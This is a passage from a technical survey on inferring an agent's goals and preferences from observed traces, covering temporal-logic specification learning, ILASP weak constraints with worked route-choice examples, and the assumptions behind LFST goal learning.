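2. Create Boolean variables for an unknown formula with *n* parts. Some of them determine which atom or operator each part has, and others determine which earlier parts the operator applies to.
3. For every trace and every moment, add a variable for whether each part holds there. Constraints make these variables follow the meaning of the operators. For example, "X key" must be true at one moment exactly when "key" is true at the next.
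4. Require the whole formula to be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative trace.
5. If the SAT solver finds a solution, read off the formula and stop. Otherwise, increase *n* by one and go back to step 2.

Neider and Gavran prove that the algorithm always stops and returns a consistent formula of the smallest possible size if no trace is both positive and negative. They define the algorithm for infinite traces that eventually repeat, but it also works for finite ones.

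With only episodes 1 and 2, the algorithm would return "X key", which means that the agent has the key at the second moment. This formula has two parts and fits both labels, but it describes the timing rather than the order. In episode 3, the agent is satisfied without having the key by the second moment, which rules the formula out. No formula with fewer than four parts fits all four episodes.

At size four, both "¬open U key" and "G (open → key)" fit. The second means that the agent has the key whenever the door is open. If the agent opens the door with the key in its hand and then puts the key down while the door is still open, only the first formula is true. If the agent never picks up the key and never opens the door, only the second is true. Neider and Gavran do not favour any of the smallest formulas over the others, but their learner can supply further consistent formulas on request,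 so an observer can see some of the alternatives, as with GULA's list of minimal rules.

The size of the puzzle grows with the cube of the number of parts and the cube of the length of each trace. For larger samples, a second algorithm runs the first one on small groups of traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. The tree is still consistent with every trace, but may not be the smallest possible formula.

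Neider and Gavran tested both algorithms on 192 samples of random traces, each sample containing 50 to 5,000 states in total. They labelled each trace by whether it satisfied a chosen formula of a kind common in practice. The SAT-based algorithm often ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000 states. With its best settings, the tree-based algorithm finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the SAT-based algorithm, although about 70% were the same size. All the labels were correct and no agent pursuing a goal produced the traces, so the results show how fast the search is but not how well it recovers goals.

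Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, also use a SAT solver, but for finite traces. They first build the formula as an automaton whose structure matches the formula's. They report that this kind of learning can need exponentially fewer examples than learning an ordinary finite-state machine. In their experiments, using the learned formulas to identify individuals from how they performed a task was about as accurate as using deep learning methods, and the learner was orders of magnitude faster.

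In this use, the positive traces come from one individual and the negative traces from others. The formula then describes how that individual differs from the others, which may have little to do with what any of them wants. If two people both want tea and one always pours the milk first, the formula "milk before tea" separates their traces perfectly. It omits the goal of having tea because both people share it, and the person who pours the milk first may not care about the order.

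Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, also look for formulas that separate two sets of plans, using a probabilistic method that can handle noisy data. Researchers are still looking for faster exact searches, and *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) links the finite-trace version of the problem to set covering.

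LTL formulas are still about particular atoms, so a formula learned for one door and its key does not apply to another building. *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) adds variables, so its formulas can express requirements such as "for every door, the agent has its key before opening it". The learner takes an agent's solutions to a few small planning problems and searches for formulas that distinguish its behaviour from other agents' across a family of similar problems. This task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. As in the tea example, a formula that distinguishes agents need not be a goal.

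### Demonstrations without failures

An observer who watches only one agent may never see it break its own rules. Suppose the agent always gets the key first, as in episodes 1 and 3. The observer could extend LFST's labels to whole histories, so that each complete trace is positive and each earlier part of it is negative because the agent carried on. The smallest LTL formula consistent with these labels is then "F open", meaning the door is open at some point. The formula doesn't require the agent to get the key first because no negative trace violates that order.

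One solution is to compare the agent with one that has no goal. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to search for LTL formulas. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, this method favours formulas that an optimal agent would violate less often than a random one, but the calculation is slow even in very small worlds.

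Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They call a condition on whole traces a *specification*, and assume that the demonstrator satisfies it at least as often as an agent acting at random would. If *N* is the number of demonstrations, *p* the share that satisfies a specification, and *r* the probability that random actions would satisfy it, the specification's probability is approximately proportional to

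exp(N · [p · ln(p / r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))]).

If *p* is less than *r*, the probability is zero. Some demonstrations may fail, so *p* need not be 1. When every demonstration succeeds, the expression simplifies to (1/r)ᴺ. A specification therefore gains support when the demonstrator satisfies it regularly but random behaviour would rarely do so.

Suppose an agent acting at random would pick up the key before opening the door half the time. After five demonstrations in which the agent gets the key first, "¬open U key" is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as a specification that every trace satisfies. But if nobody can open the door without the key, and random actions would always lead to the key eventually, *r* is 1 and the formula is no more probable than that specification. The agent would then get the key first because of the lock, so the order would not be evidence of what it wants.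 An observer needs an action model to tell these cases apart, and this method assumes that one is available.

Among specifications that all the demonstrations satisfy, the formula favours the one that random behaviour is least likely to satisfy. It would therefore favour a specification that allowed only the demonstrated traces over any more general one, although nobody would accept that specification as the agent's goal. The method avoids this only because it chooses from a prepared set of candidates, so the choice of candidates is as important here as in ordinary goal recognition.

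The algorithm orders the specifications by implication and searches them starting with the narrowest. It calculates *r* for a specification only if more demonstrations satisfy it than satisfy any of the narrower ones directly before it. If just as many demonstrations satisfy one of those narrower specifications, the narrower one is at least as probable, so the algorithm does not need to check the broader one.

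The experiment takes place in a grid with coloured tiles. A robot already has the task of reaching a yellow charging tile without touching red tiles, which are lava. A person gives five demonstrations to teach it a further rule, which is that after stepping on a blue water tile it must dry off on a brown tile before charging. From 930 candidates, the algorithm found the specification

H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

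These operators refer to the past. H means "at every moment so far", P means "at least once so far", and S means "since". The formula requires that whenever the robot is on yellow and has been on blue at some point, it has not been on blue since it last visited brown. The sequence blue, brown, yellow satisfies the formula, but brown, blue, yellow violates it, although both contain the same tiles and end on yellow.

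The search took about 95 seconds and calculated *r* for 172 candidates, which was about 5.5 times as fast as calculating it for every candidate. It found exactly the rule the person had in mind, but the conditions were favourable because the candidates included the correct rule and the person chose demonstrations to teach it. A robot pursuing its own goals might never get wet, and an observer would then have no evidence for the rule.

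The robot can join the new specification to its original task with "and". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a numerical reward that they learned for charging while avoiding lava. The reward produced the right behaviour in the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the route with the highest total reward went through lava. With the logical specification, no amount of reward can make up for touching a red tile.

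Two follow-ups extend the approach. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduces the running time of a more detailed probabilistic model from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021) searches among automata, using a planner together with any algorithm that learns a concept from positive and negative examples. This method can explore sets of candidates too large to list, but a person must still define the atoms, and the tests used only a few.

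### Restrictions on how an agent reaches its goal

The drying rule is a constraint, which limits how the robot may reach its goal but is not itself a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning through logic constraint inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens) infers such constraints, as does *ILCL* (2025), which deals with demonstrations under temporal constraints.

A detour is typical evidence for a constraint. Suppose someone crossing a room to reach a lamp always walks around a rug, although the direct route is shorter. If the observer knows the goal and assumes that the person otherwise takes the shortest route, "never step on the rug" explains the extra steps. But the person might only prefer to keep the rug clean, and would walk across it if the way around were much longer. Both explanations fit the observed walks if the detour is short. A much longer detour could distinguish them, because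 only someone under a strict constraint would still take it.

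## Learning what an agent prefers, 2004 to 2026

The person who avoids the rug only when the detour is short has a preference. A goal divides states into those that satisfy the agent and those that don't, whereas a preference ranks them, so one acceptable state can be better than another. To learn that ranking, an observer needs to know what the agent turned down as well as what it chose.

### What an action reveals

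In *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, Lang (2004) works out what an observer can infer from an action by considering what else the agent could have done. The agent has a goal, which is a set of states, and an order of preference over plans. It follows a *non-dominated* plan for reaching the goal, meaning that no other plan that reaches it is strictly better. A set of states is a plausible goal if some non-dominated plan for reaching it begins with the actions observed so far.

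The observer has to assume the order over plans. Lang considers several, including these two:

- *by length*: a plan with fewer actions is better;
- *by inclusion*: a plan is better than another if deleting actions from the other produces it.

An agent that follows the inclusion order avoids pointless steps but may miss the shortest route. The order suits an observer who knows that every action has a cost but not how large each cost is.

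In the first door-and-lamp episode, the agent closed the door, switched on the lamp and stopped. LFST returned the goal "on" from this trace alone. Lang's test rejects that goal under either order, because an agent that only wanted the lamp on could have left the door alone. The inclusion order leaves 16 of the 32 goals consistent with the trace, those in which the state (open, on, in) is not a success. The length order leaves eight, because it also rules out goals that the agent could have reached by just walking outside.

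Lang's example is a map of nine places. A is joined to B, C, D and F. C and G are each joined to D and E. A path runs from F through H and I to G. The agent starts at A, and the observer knows only that it is heading for a single place. If it moves to D and always takes a shortest route, it must be heading for D, G or I. Under the inclusion order, it could also be heading for E or H, because the routes there through D and G are longer than necessary but have no step the agent could leave out and still arrive.

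If the agent then moves from D to C, its route is not the start of a shortest route to any destination. Lang takes an empty list of possible destinations to mean that the agent is less rational than the observer assumed. He offers a weaker test based only on the latest move, which leaves C and E as possible destinations. He also sketches a graded test, which divides the length of the agent's route by the length of the shortest one. Reaching E this way takes three moves instead of two, a ratio of 1.5. Reaching C takes two moves instead of one, a ratio of 2, so E is more plausible.

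An action can also reveal what the agent believes. Suppose there are two hidden switches, *x* and *y*, and the observer knows that the agent wants *x* on. The agent can flip either switch, test whether *y* is on, or test whether both are on. It flips *y*, which doesn't affect *x*. This makes sense if the agent knows that *y* is off but doesn't know whether *x* is on, because once *y* is on, the test for both switches will show whether *x* is on. Lang calculates that the only other initial belief that explains the action is that exactly one of the switches is on.

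When the observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs, the same actions can fit different goals. Suppose the agent tests *y*, finds it on, and flips *x*. If it initially believed that *x* was on, it wants *x* off and *y* on. If it believed that *x* was off, it wants both on. Lang assumes that the agent's beliefs are true but possibly incomplete, and that the observer knows the result of every test.

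Goals in Lang's model are still all-or-nothing, and he notes that a more general model would rank the states themselves. His observer also assumes an order over plans instead of learning one.

### Preferences as weak constraints

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is a family of ILP systems that can learn an order from examples. It uses answer set programming (ASP), where a program describes a problem and its *answer sets*, which are sets of atoms, are the solutions. The test for a candidate set deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, then removes the remaining "not" conditions. The candidate is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the resulting rules. For example, the rules `walk :- not drive.` and `drive :- not walk.` have two answer sets, {walk} and {drive}.

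A *hard constraint* removes answer sets, as "never step on the rug" would. A *weak constraint* removes none but adds to the cost of some of them:

`:~ on_rug(S). [2@1, S]`

This adds a penalty of 2, at priority level 1, for each step S on the rug. The S in the brackets makes the program count each step separately. Without it, the total penalty would be 2 for one or more steps on the rug.

The program adds up the costs at each level. One answer set is better than another if its cost is lower at the highest level where their costs differ, so a lower level matters only when all the higher ones are tied. A large gain on one consideration can make up for a small loss on another at the same level, but not for a loss at a higher level.

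In *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2020) give an example in which ILASP learns a traveller's preferences between journeys as three weak constraints, each at its own priority level. In order of importance, they penalise walks through areas with a crime rating above 3, bus rides, and distance walked. One journey has a 500-metre walk through an area rated 2 and then a bus ride. Another has a bus ride and then a 1,000-metre walk through an area rated 5. Only the second journey violates the most important constraint, so the traveller prefers the first, regardless of the other two constraints.

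### Ordering examples and the guarantee

Positive and negative examples cannot teach a learner weak constraints, because the examples show which answer sets should exist and weak constraints do not affect that. A learner that favours short programs would therefore always leave weak constraints out.

In *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, Law, Russo and Broda (2015) add *ordering examples*, pairs of descriptions where the first is preferred to the second. A description lists some atoms that must be true and some that must be false, so several answer sets may match it. A *brave* ordering requires at least one answer set matching the first description to be better than at least one matching the second. A *cautious* ordering requires every answer set matching the first description to be better than every one matching the second. If each description matches exactly one answer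 set, as in the journey example, the two are equivalent.

The learning task has four inputs: background knowledge B, a set of rules that the learner may use, positive and negative examples, and ordering examples. A hypothesis H is a solution if it uses only the permitted rules and, together with B, meets these conditions:

- every positive example matches at least one answer set;
- no negative example matches any answer set;
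- every brave and every cautious ordering holds.

An *optimal* solution has the fewest literals. The algorithm ILASP2 looks for the shortest hypotheses that fit the positive examples and the brave orderings. If one of these hypotheses violates a negative example or a cautious ordering, ILASP2 records the answer set or pair of answer sets responsible and excludes every hypothesis that would fail for the same reason. On a task of learning the rules of sudoku, an earlier version ruled out 332,437 hypotheses one by one and took 486 seconds. ILASP2 recorded nine such reasons and took 0.69 seconds.

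Law and colleagues proved that if ILASP2 terminates, it returns exactly the set of optimal solutions, so it is sound and complete. It always terminates if the background knowledge and the permitted rules expand into finitely many rules without variables. Like the earlier guarantees, this one concerns only the examples. An accurate description of the agent's real preferences may be longer than the shortest solution, or may depend on something that the permitted rules cannot express.

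### Choosing between short and safe routes

Suppose an observer watches someone choose between routes that differ in length and in the number of dangerous road crossings. The observer records two choices:

| Choice | Route taken | Route rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 km, 1 crossing | 4 km, 2 crossings |
| 2 | 3 km, 3 crossings | 8 km, 2 crossings |

The learner may use a weak constraint that costs 1 per kilometre and another that costs a whole number *w* per crossing. If both are at the same level, choice 1 requires

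6 + w < 4 + 2w, so w > 2,

and choice 2 requires

3 + 3w < 8 + 2w, so w < 5.

The table compares the cost of the route taken with that of the route rejected.

| w | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 and 8 | 9 and 12 | no |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | 12 and 14 | yes |
| 4 | 10 and 12 | 15 and 16 | yes |
| 5 | 11 and 14 | 18 and 18 | no |

The choices also rule out putting safety and distance at separate levels. Someone who always put safety first would have taken the 8 km route in choice 2, and someone who always put distance first would have taken the 4 km route in choice 1. Neither constraint is enough alone, so the solutions with w = 3 and w = 4 are both optimal.

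The observer could tell w = 3 from w = 4 by watching the person choose between a 2 km route with three crossings and a 9 km route with one, but not by watching the person repeat the first two choices. With w = 3, the costs are 11 and 12, so the person should take the short route. With w = 4, they are 14 and 13, so the person should take the long one.

All this assumes that the person knew about both routes and could have taken either. If roadworks had closed the 4 km route, choice 1 would provide no evidence that crossings matter.

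### How many choices a learner needs

Law and colleagues first tested ILASP2 on an academic's preferences for interview times. There were nine possible slots over three days, and the learner could choose from 184 weak constraints. The researchers generated 100 sets of hidden preferences, each with one to three weak constraints, and measured how often the learned and hidden preferences ranked two timetables the same way. With about ten ordering examples, accuracy reached 90%. Timetable descriptions that specified half the slots or fewer were of little use.

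In *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, Law, Russo and Broda (2016) then tested their learner on journeys from a traffic simulator, with randomly generated crime ratings. Accuracy levelled off at about 85% after roughly 20 examples. The training examples included only pairs in which one journey was better, so the learner was often wrong about equally good journeys. When half the examples were ties, accuracy rose to about 93% after 40 examples.

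This version, ILASP2i, starts with no examples and adds one only when it contradicts the current hypothesis, much as a SMILE learner collects counterexamples from its critics. It can be over 100 times as fast as ILASP2, but it returns only one optimal solution. The observer of the two route choices would therefore get w = 3 or w = 4, but not both.

One of the speed tests is closer to learning from an agent's observed behaviour. The task was to learn why some traces through a grid were preferable to others, using 172 positive, 228 negative and 390 ordering examples. ILASP2i finished in just under seven minutes, whereas ILASP2 ran out of memory. The researchers report no accuracy for this task.

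In the interview and journey tests, the hidden preferences were among the weak constraints the learner was allowed to use. A person's preferences may not have that form.

### Noisy choices

People misjudge distances, press the wrong button and change their minds. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, therefore give each example a penalty that a hypothesis pays if it fails to fit that example. The learner minimises

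length of H + total penalty of the examples that H does not fit.

The learned hypothesis must still satisfy every example with an infinite penalty. It may contradict some of the others, because the guarantee is now that no permitted hypothesis has a lower total.

The size of the penalties affects which choices the learner treats as mistakes. Suppose the observer of the routes also sees the person take the 4 km route over the 6 km one, reversing choice 1. No hypothesis fits both choices. If each choice has a penalty of 1, using both constraints with w = 3 scores 2 for length and 1 for the reversal, a total of 3. Using distance alone scores 1 for length and 1 for choice 1, a total of 2, so the learner selects it and treats crossings as irrelevant.

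If the observer had seen choices 1 and 2 four times each, distance alone would have a total penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. The learner would then keep both constraints, with a total penalty of 3, and treat the reversal as noise.

Law and colleagues tested this method, ILASP3, on journey preferences in which some orderings, chosen at random, were wrong. Average accuracy was over 90% when 20% of the orderings were wrong and just under 80% when 40% were. Consistent errors, such as a person always overestimating the length of one road, would be harder to distinguish from a preference.

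### People's choices

The 2018 paper also uses two surveys. In one, 60 people compared every pair of ten cars, giving 45 answers each. In the other, people ranked ten kinds of sushi, which also gives 45 pairs per person. The table shows the average accuracy on held-out pairs. The figures for the other methods come from earlier work by Qomariyah and Kazakov.

| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
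| Support vector machine (a statistical classifier) | 83.2% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 74.7% | 81% |
| Aleph (an ILP system without weak constraints) | 72.9% | 78% |
| ILASP3 | 88.0% | 84% |

Predicting a held-back pair can be too easy. If someone prefers car *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the learner can infer the answer for *a* and *c* without any information about the cars themselves. Law and colleagues therefore ran a harder version in which they held back every pair that included a particular car, and ILASP3 still scored 86.3%.

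The learned preferences are easy to read. One person preferred, in order of importance, hybrids, automatic sedans, smaller engines, and sedans over SUVs. But these preferences were learned from a survey in which nobody had to pay for a car and the researchers recorded exactly which options each participant saw.

*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) extends a newer ILASP approach to weak constraints. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, use ILASP to explain neural networks that predict people's tastes in food. They collected 210 comparisons from each of 54 people, covering 100 recipes from an Italian cookery website, and trained networks on these comparisons. ILASP then learned weak constraints from the networks' predictions. They could not use FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP, because it doesn't support ordering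 examples for learning weak constraints.

ILASP is slow on recipes because they have many features, so Fossemò and colleagues first used principal component analysis to combine these into fewer features. They report that this made the rules match the networks better and reduced the running time even in the worst cases. An observer can query a network about any pair of recipes, but can rarely do this with an agent during its normal activity. The resulting rules describe the network, so if it predicts a person's taste wrongly, rules that match it accurately will repeat the error.

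### The LFST proposal

In 2021, Lorthioir and colleagues proposed adding preferences to LFST, but did not test the idea. Once LFST has found the goals, the observer uses an action model to check which other goals the agent could have reached from each state along its trace. The observer counts how often the agent chose one goal over another. If the agent chose A over B several times and never the reverse, the observer assumes a strict preference for A; otherwise the preference is weaker.

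They would then write "A preferred to B" as

A ∨ (¬A ∧ B),

with the intended meaning that the agent settles for B only when A is out of reach. But the formula is logically equivalent to "A or B":

A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) = (A ∨ ¬A) ∧ (A ∨ B) = A ∨ B.

The formula for the opposite preference, B ∨ (¬B ∧ A), also reduces to A ∨ B. With three goals, all six possible orders reduce to A ∨ B ∨ C. The formula therefore covers the right states but loses the order of preference.

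The formula ¬A means that A is false in the final state, not that the agent was unable to reach A. Whether the agent could reach A depends on the starting point and the action model, which a formula about the final state does not contain. The preference order has to come from the counts, and only cases where the agent could have reached either goal are informative.

The two-goal agent from the SMILE example shows how this could work. Let A be "closed, on" and B be "open, in". The table gives the number of actions needed to reach each goal from the start of each episode.

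| Episode | Start | Actions to A | Actions to B | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, on, out | 1 | 1 | B |
| 2 | closed, off, in | 1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | closed, off, out | 1 | 2 | A |
| 4 | closed, off, in | 1 | 1 | B |

The agent could reach both goals in every episode, and it chose each of them twice. But in episode 3, A was closer, so the agent may have chosen it to save effort. In the other three episodes, it chose B twice and A once. Lorthioir and colleagues want to start with a model that ignores how difficult each goal is to reach, which would count episode 3 the same as the others.

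Episodes 2 and 4 begin in the same state and end at different goals, so no strict preference between A and B fits both. The agent may be indifferent, or its choice may depend on something the observer did not record.

An observer could keep the order by turning each of these choices into an ordering example for ILASP and including the number of actions in the description. Weak constraints could then represent the trade-off between the goal and the effort, as they did for crossings and kilometres.

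### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose someone chooses route X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In ILASP, each route has a penalty, and X's would have to be lower than Y's, Y's lower than Z's, and Z's lower than X's. No penalties can satisfy this, even with priority levels.

The 2015 paper by Law and colleagues proves that a task with a cycle of cautious orderings has no solution. A task with a cycle of brave orderings may still have one, because each ordering needs only one suitable pair of answer sets, and the pair can differ between orderings. With penalties, the learner can return an answer but has to give up at least one choice in the cycle. In the car survey, some people's answers were cyclic, so no set of weak constraints could fit them all. The sushi survey could not reveal such cycles because participants gave a complete ranking.

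Ties cause a similar problem. Fossemò and colleagues treat two recipes as an uncertain pair if they have the same cost, so if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X must tie with Z. But a person may be unsure about X and Y, and about Y and Z, while clearly preferring X to Z. Weak constraints can't express this, whereas Lang's orders can because they allow two plans to be incomparable.

Lang requires the order to be transitive, so that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. This rules out cycles of strict preference, in which every plan is worse than another plan in the cycle. If the only plans that reached the goal formed such a cycle, all of them would be dominated, and the observer could not recognise the goal from any of the agent's actions.

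The LFST proposal also needs a transitive order. Lorthioir and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be transitive, and cite the Condorcet paradox, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even when every voter's ranking is consistent, so it is evidence about groups. The answers to the car survey are more direct evidence about individuals.

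If an agent had cyclic preferences among three goals, no ranking would match its choices, and the proposed formula would still reduce to "A or B or C". The table of counts would show the cycle. A cycle can also come from a missing variable, for example if the agent chose Z over X only when it was raining. If the observer has recorded the weather, ILASP can attach it to each example as a separate set of facts.

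## When the inferred goal is the agent's real goal

In work on LFIT and SMILE, "sound" has weaker meanings than in logic, where an argument is sound if its conclusion follows from true premises. LF1T's program is sound because it never contradicts a recorded transition. SMILE is sound because each completed revision leaves the group with a hypothesis that fits all its members' examples, and LFST gives a single observer much the same guarantee. An observer who wants to help or stop an agent instead needs a formula that holds in exactly the states that would satisfy the agent.

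If the agent has several goals, the observer may also want each term to be one of them, which neither SMILE nor LFST guarantees.

### Counting the goals that remain

The two door-and-lamp episodes contain four transitions, each from a different one of the eight states. The other four states could each lead to any of the eight, so 8⁴ = 4,096 transition functions agree with the episodes. Even the correct function would describe only which state comes next, not the agent's goal.

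Labelled states are more informative because the labels record whether the agent succeeded. But each unlabelled state may or may not satisfy the agent, so with *u* unlabelled states, 2ᵘ goals fit the data. In the example, 32 goals remain after the first trace and four after both. Sharing examples in a group helps only by adding labels, and each new label halves the number of goals. Twenty true-or-false variables give 1,048,576 states, so a thousand labels would leave 2 to the power of 1,047,576 goals.

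To infer more, the observer has to assume something about the goal or the agent. The table shows the effect of two such assumptions: that the goal is a single term, and that the agent always reaches a goal that is one action away (the *one-step assumption*).

| Information | Any goal | Single-term goals |
|---|---|---|
| No observations | 256 | 27 |
| Trace 1 | 32 | 4 |
| Both traces | 4 | 1 |
| Trace 1 and the one-step assumption | 8 | 2 |
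| Both traces and the one-step assumption | 1 | 1 |

A preference for short formulas can also settle the choice, but after the first trace it wrongly favours "on".

### What the agent could have done

Lorthioir and colleagues proposed the one-step assumption in 2018. Whenever the agent acts and has still not succeeded, the observer works out every state the agent could have reached with that action and labels them all negative. Working out these states requires an action model.

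In the first trace, the agent starts inside with the door open and the lamp off, and closes the door. It could have switched on the lamp or walked outside instead. Since closing the door did not complete its goal, the one-step assumption rules out (open, on, in) and (open, off, out) as goal states. The agent reaches its goal with the next action, so nothing follows about the alternatives to that action. Three states remain unlabelled, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible goals. LFST can no longer return "on", because that term covers (open, on, in). It returns the correct goal, "closed, on", from a single trace.

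After both traces and the first trace's alternatives, only (closed, off, out) has no label. In the second trace, the agent could have reached this state by closing the door first, so it is not a goal state either. All eight states now have labels, and only "closed and on" fits them.

The conclusion is reliable only if the assumption holds. Suppose another agent wants only the lamp on, but habitually closes the door when it comes in. It produces the same first trace. Without the assumption, LFST returns "on", which is correct for this agent. With the assumption, it returns "closed, on", which is wrong. The observer cannot tell from the trace which agent it is watching.

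The assumption can also fail because of what the agent believes or can do. It may wrongly believe that the lamp is broken, or the open door may block the switch without the observer realising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that reward inference can fail catastrophically when the observer is wrong about which choices the agent has. Persiani and Hellström's algorithm infers an unknown agent's beliefs together with its goals and intentions, using belief-desire-intention models that the observer already has and assuming that the agent is rational.

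### Agents that take shortest plans

In 2021, Lorthioir and colleagues also considered an agent that knows its environment fully and always takes a shortest plan. For a trace of size *K*, they proposed labelling as negative all the states reachable from state *i* in *K* − *i* steps. As written, this bound is one step too large. The agent needed that many steps to get from state *i* to the end, so the final state would be both a positive and a negative example, and no formula could be consistent with the examples. The bound would also exclude any other goal that was equally close.

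If the agent followed a shortest plan, the observer can rule out only states that the agent could have reached in fewer steps than it took. The observer needs to check this only from the start of the trace. This is because, if the agent took *k* steps in total, any state it could reach in fewer than *k* − *i* steps from its position after *i* steps is also reachable from the start in fewer than *k* steps.

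For the first door-and-lamp trace, this gives the same eight goals as the one-step assumption. The two assumptions differ for longer traces. Suppose an agent wants the door closed, the lamp on and itself inside. It starts at (open, off, out), walks in, closes the door, switches on the lamp and stops.

| Assumption | Negative states | Goals left | LFST returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16 | on |
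| One step | 6 | 2 | closed, on |
| Shortest plan | 7 | 1 | closed, on, in |

The state that separates the last two rows is (closed, on, out). The agent could have reached it in two actions but was never one action away from it before its last move. An agent that plans only one step ahead might overlook this state, but one that takes shortest plans would have stopped there if it had satisfied its goal.

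### The experiment with extra negative examples

Lorthioir and colleagues tested the one-step assumption in a 4 × 4 GridWorld with a known action model. LFST started with 192 positive and 776 negative examples, and the assumption increased the negatives to 2,074. The learned terms were then closer to the real goals. The paper shows this only as a graph of syntactic distance, which ignores missed goals, and gives no accuracy or recall for this test.

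The increase in examples is also hard to interpret. A state in this world consists of one of 16 positions and four walls that are each present or absent, so at most 16 × 2⁴ = 256 states are possible. Most of the 2,074 examples must therefore be repeats, which cannot eliminate more terms. The assumption would also create false labels if the agent set out for one dead end and walked past the entrance to another.

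### Learning the action model from the same recordings

The observer may not have an action model. Lorthioir and colleagues hoped to learn one with LFIT or SMILE, but no later paper appears to have connected either to LFST. They report that LFIT has difficulty because an agent with a goal never makes many of the possible moves.

This is a serious problem here because the observer needs to know the results of exactly the actions the agent did not take. In the door-and-lamp episodes, the agent never switches on the lamp from (open, off, in). LF1T's program makes every atom false in an unseen situation, so it would predict (open, off, out) and miss the useful negative example, (open, on, in). GULA's program would allow any next state. This over-approximation is safe for ruling out transitions, but if the observer used every allowed state as a negative example, the agent's real goal states would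 be among them.

A learner that uses STRIPS rules can do better, because it assumes that an action leaves everything except its effects unchanged. The agent switches on the lamp once with the door closed and once with it open, and the only atom common to both starting states is "lamp off". The learner can conclude that the action works whenever the lamp is off and changes only the lamp. It can learn the rule for closing the door in the same way. These two rules supply both missing labels, so the two recordings, the STRIPS convention and the one-step assumption are enough to identify "closed and on". The example is simple because each action always works and changes one variable.

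Research on ordinary goal recognition now also uses learned models. Some recognisers learn a policy for each candidate goal by reinforcement learning, and *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) applies imitation learning to the problem.

### When LFST's own assumptions fail

Even without an action model, LFST relies on the observer knowing when the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent in the first trace reaches its goal and then walks outside, where the recording ends. If the observer takes the last state as the success, the real success becomes a negative example and LFST returns "outside". An observer who doesn't assume which of the four visited states was a success can conclude only that at least one of them was, which rules out just 16 of the 256 possible goals. Lorthioir and colleagues say the main weakness of their method is the difficulty of knowing when an agent has reached its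 goal. They suggest learning throughout the agent's actions as a possible remedy.

An agent may also pass through a goal state without stopping, perhaps because it has not noticed that it succeeded. Suppose the agent from the first trace is later outside with the lamp on and the door open. It closes the door, which achieves its goal, then comes in and stops. The state (closed, on, out) is now a negative example. From this recording and the first trace, LFST returns "on, in", which fits all the labels but is wrong. If the observer then adds the second trace, which ends in (closed, on, out), that state is both positive and negative and no formula fits, which at least shows that one of the assumptions is false.

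Leaving out a relevant variable can also produce a contradiction, as when nobody records the lamp. But the omission can go unnoticed if another variable is correlated with the missing one. For example, an agent that wants a warm room may close the door in every episode and then stop. If the observer doesn't record the temperature, the goal "door closed" will fit every episode until a warm day, when the agent leaves the door open.

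A changing goal has similar effects. On Monday, an agent inside the room wants the lamp on, switches it on and stops. On Tuesday, the agent is outside and wants the lamp off, switches it off and stops. The door is open throughout. LFST returns "on, in; or off, out", as if the agent's goal depended on its location. If the agent had been inside on both days, each day's end state would have been the other day's start state, and the observer would have seen the conflict. Lorthioir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle an agent that changes its goal or one that repeats the same cycle of actions.

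LFST already misses goals that the agent never reaches, and assumptions about planning can make this worse. If a goal is one action away but that action is very costly, the agent may go elsewhere. LFST on its own would leave the goal state unlabelled, but the one-step assumption would make it a negative example. The observer would then have evidence against a real goal, rather than no evidence for it.

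### How hard it is to learn a DNF

Even if all of LFST's assumptions hold, the observer has to find a good formula from a limited number of examples in a reasonable time. Computational learning theory studies this problem and offers another kind of guarantee. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learner returns, with high probability, a formula that misclassifies only a small share of new examples.

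The amount of data need not be large. Let |H| be the number of formulas the learner may choose from. A formula that misclassifies more than a share ε of examples has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of fitting *m* independent ones. The chance that any such formula fits them all is therefore at most

|H| · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 20 true-or-false variables, there are 3²⁰ possible terms and so at most 3⁶⁰ formulas with three terms. With about 655 examples, the chance of returning a formula whose error is above 10% is less than 5%.

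However, this calculation requires independent examples from the same source as the new ones. Successive states in a trace differ by a single action, and they come from routes the agent chose. At best, the guarantee would cover the kinds of state the agent usually visits, but not an unfamiliar situation, such as a broken switch, where knowing the real goal would be most useful.

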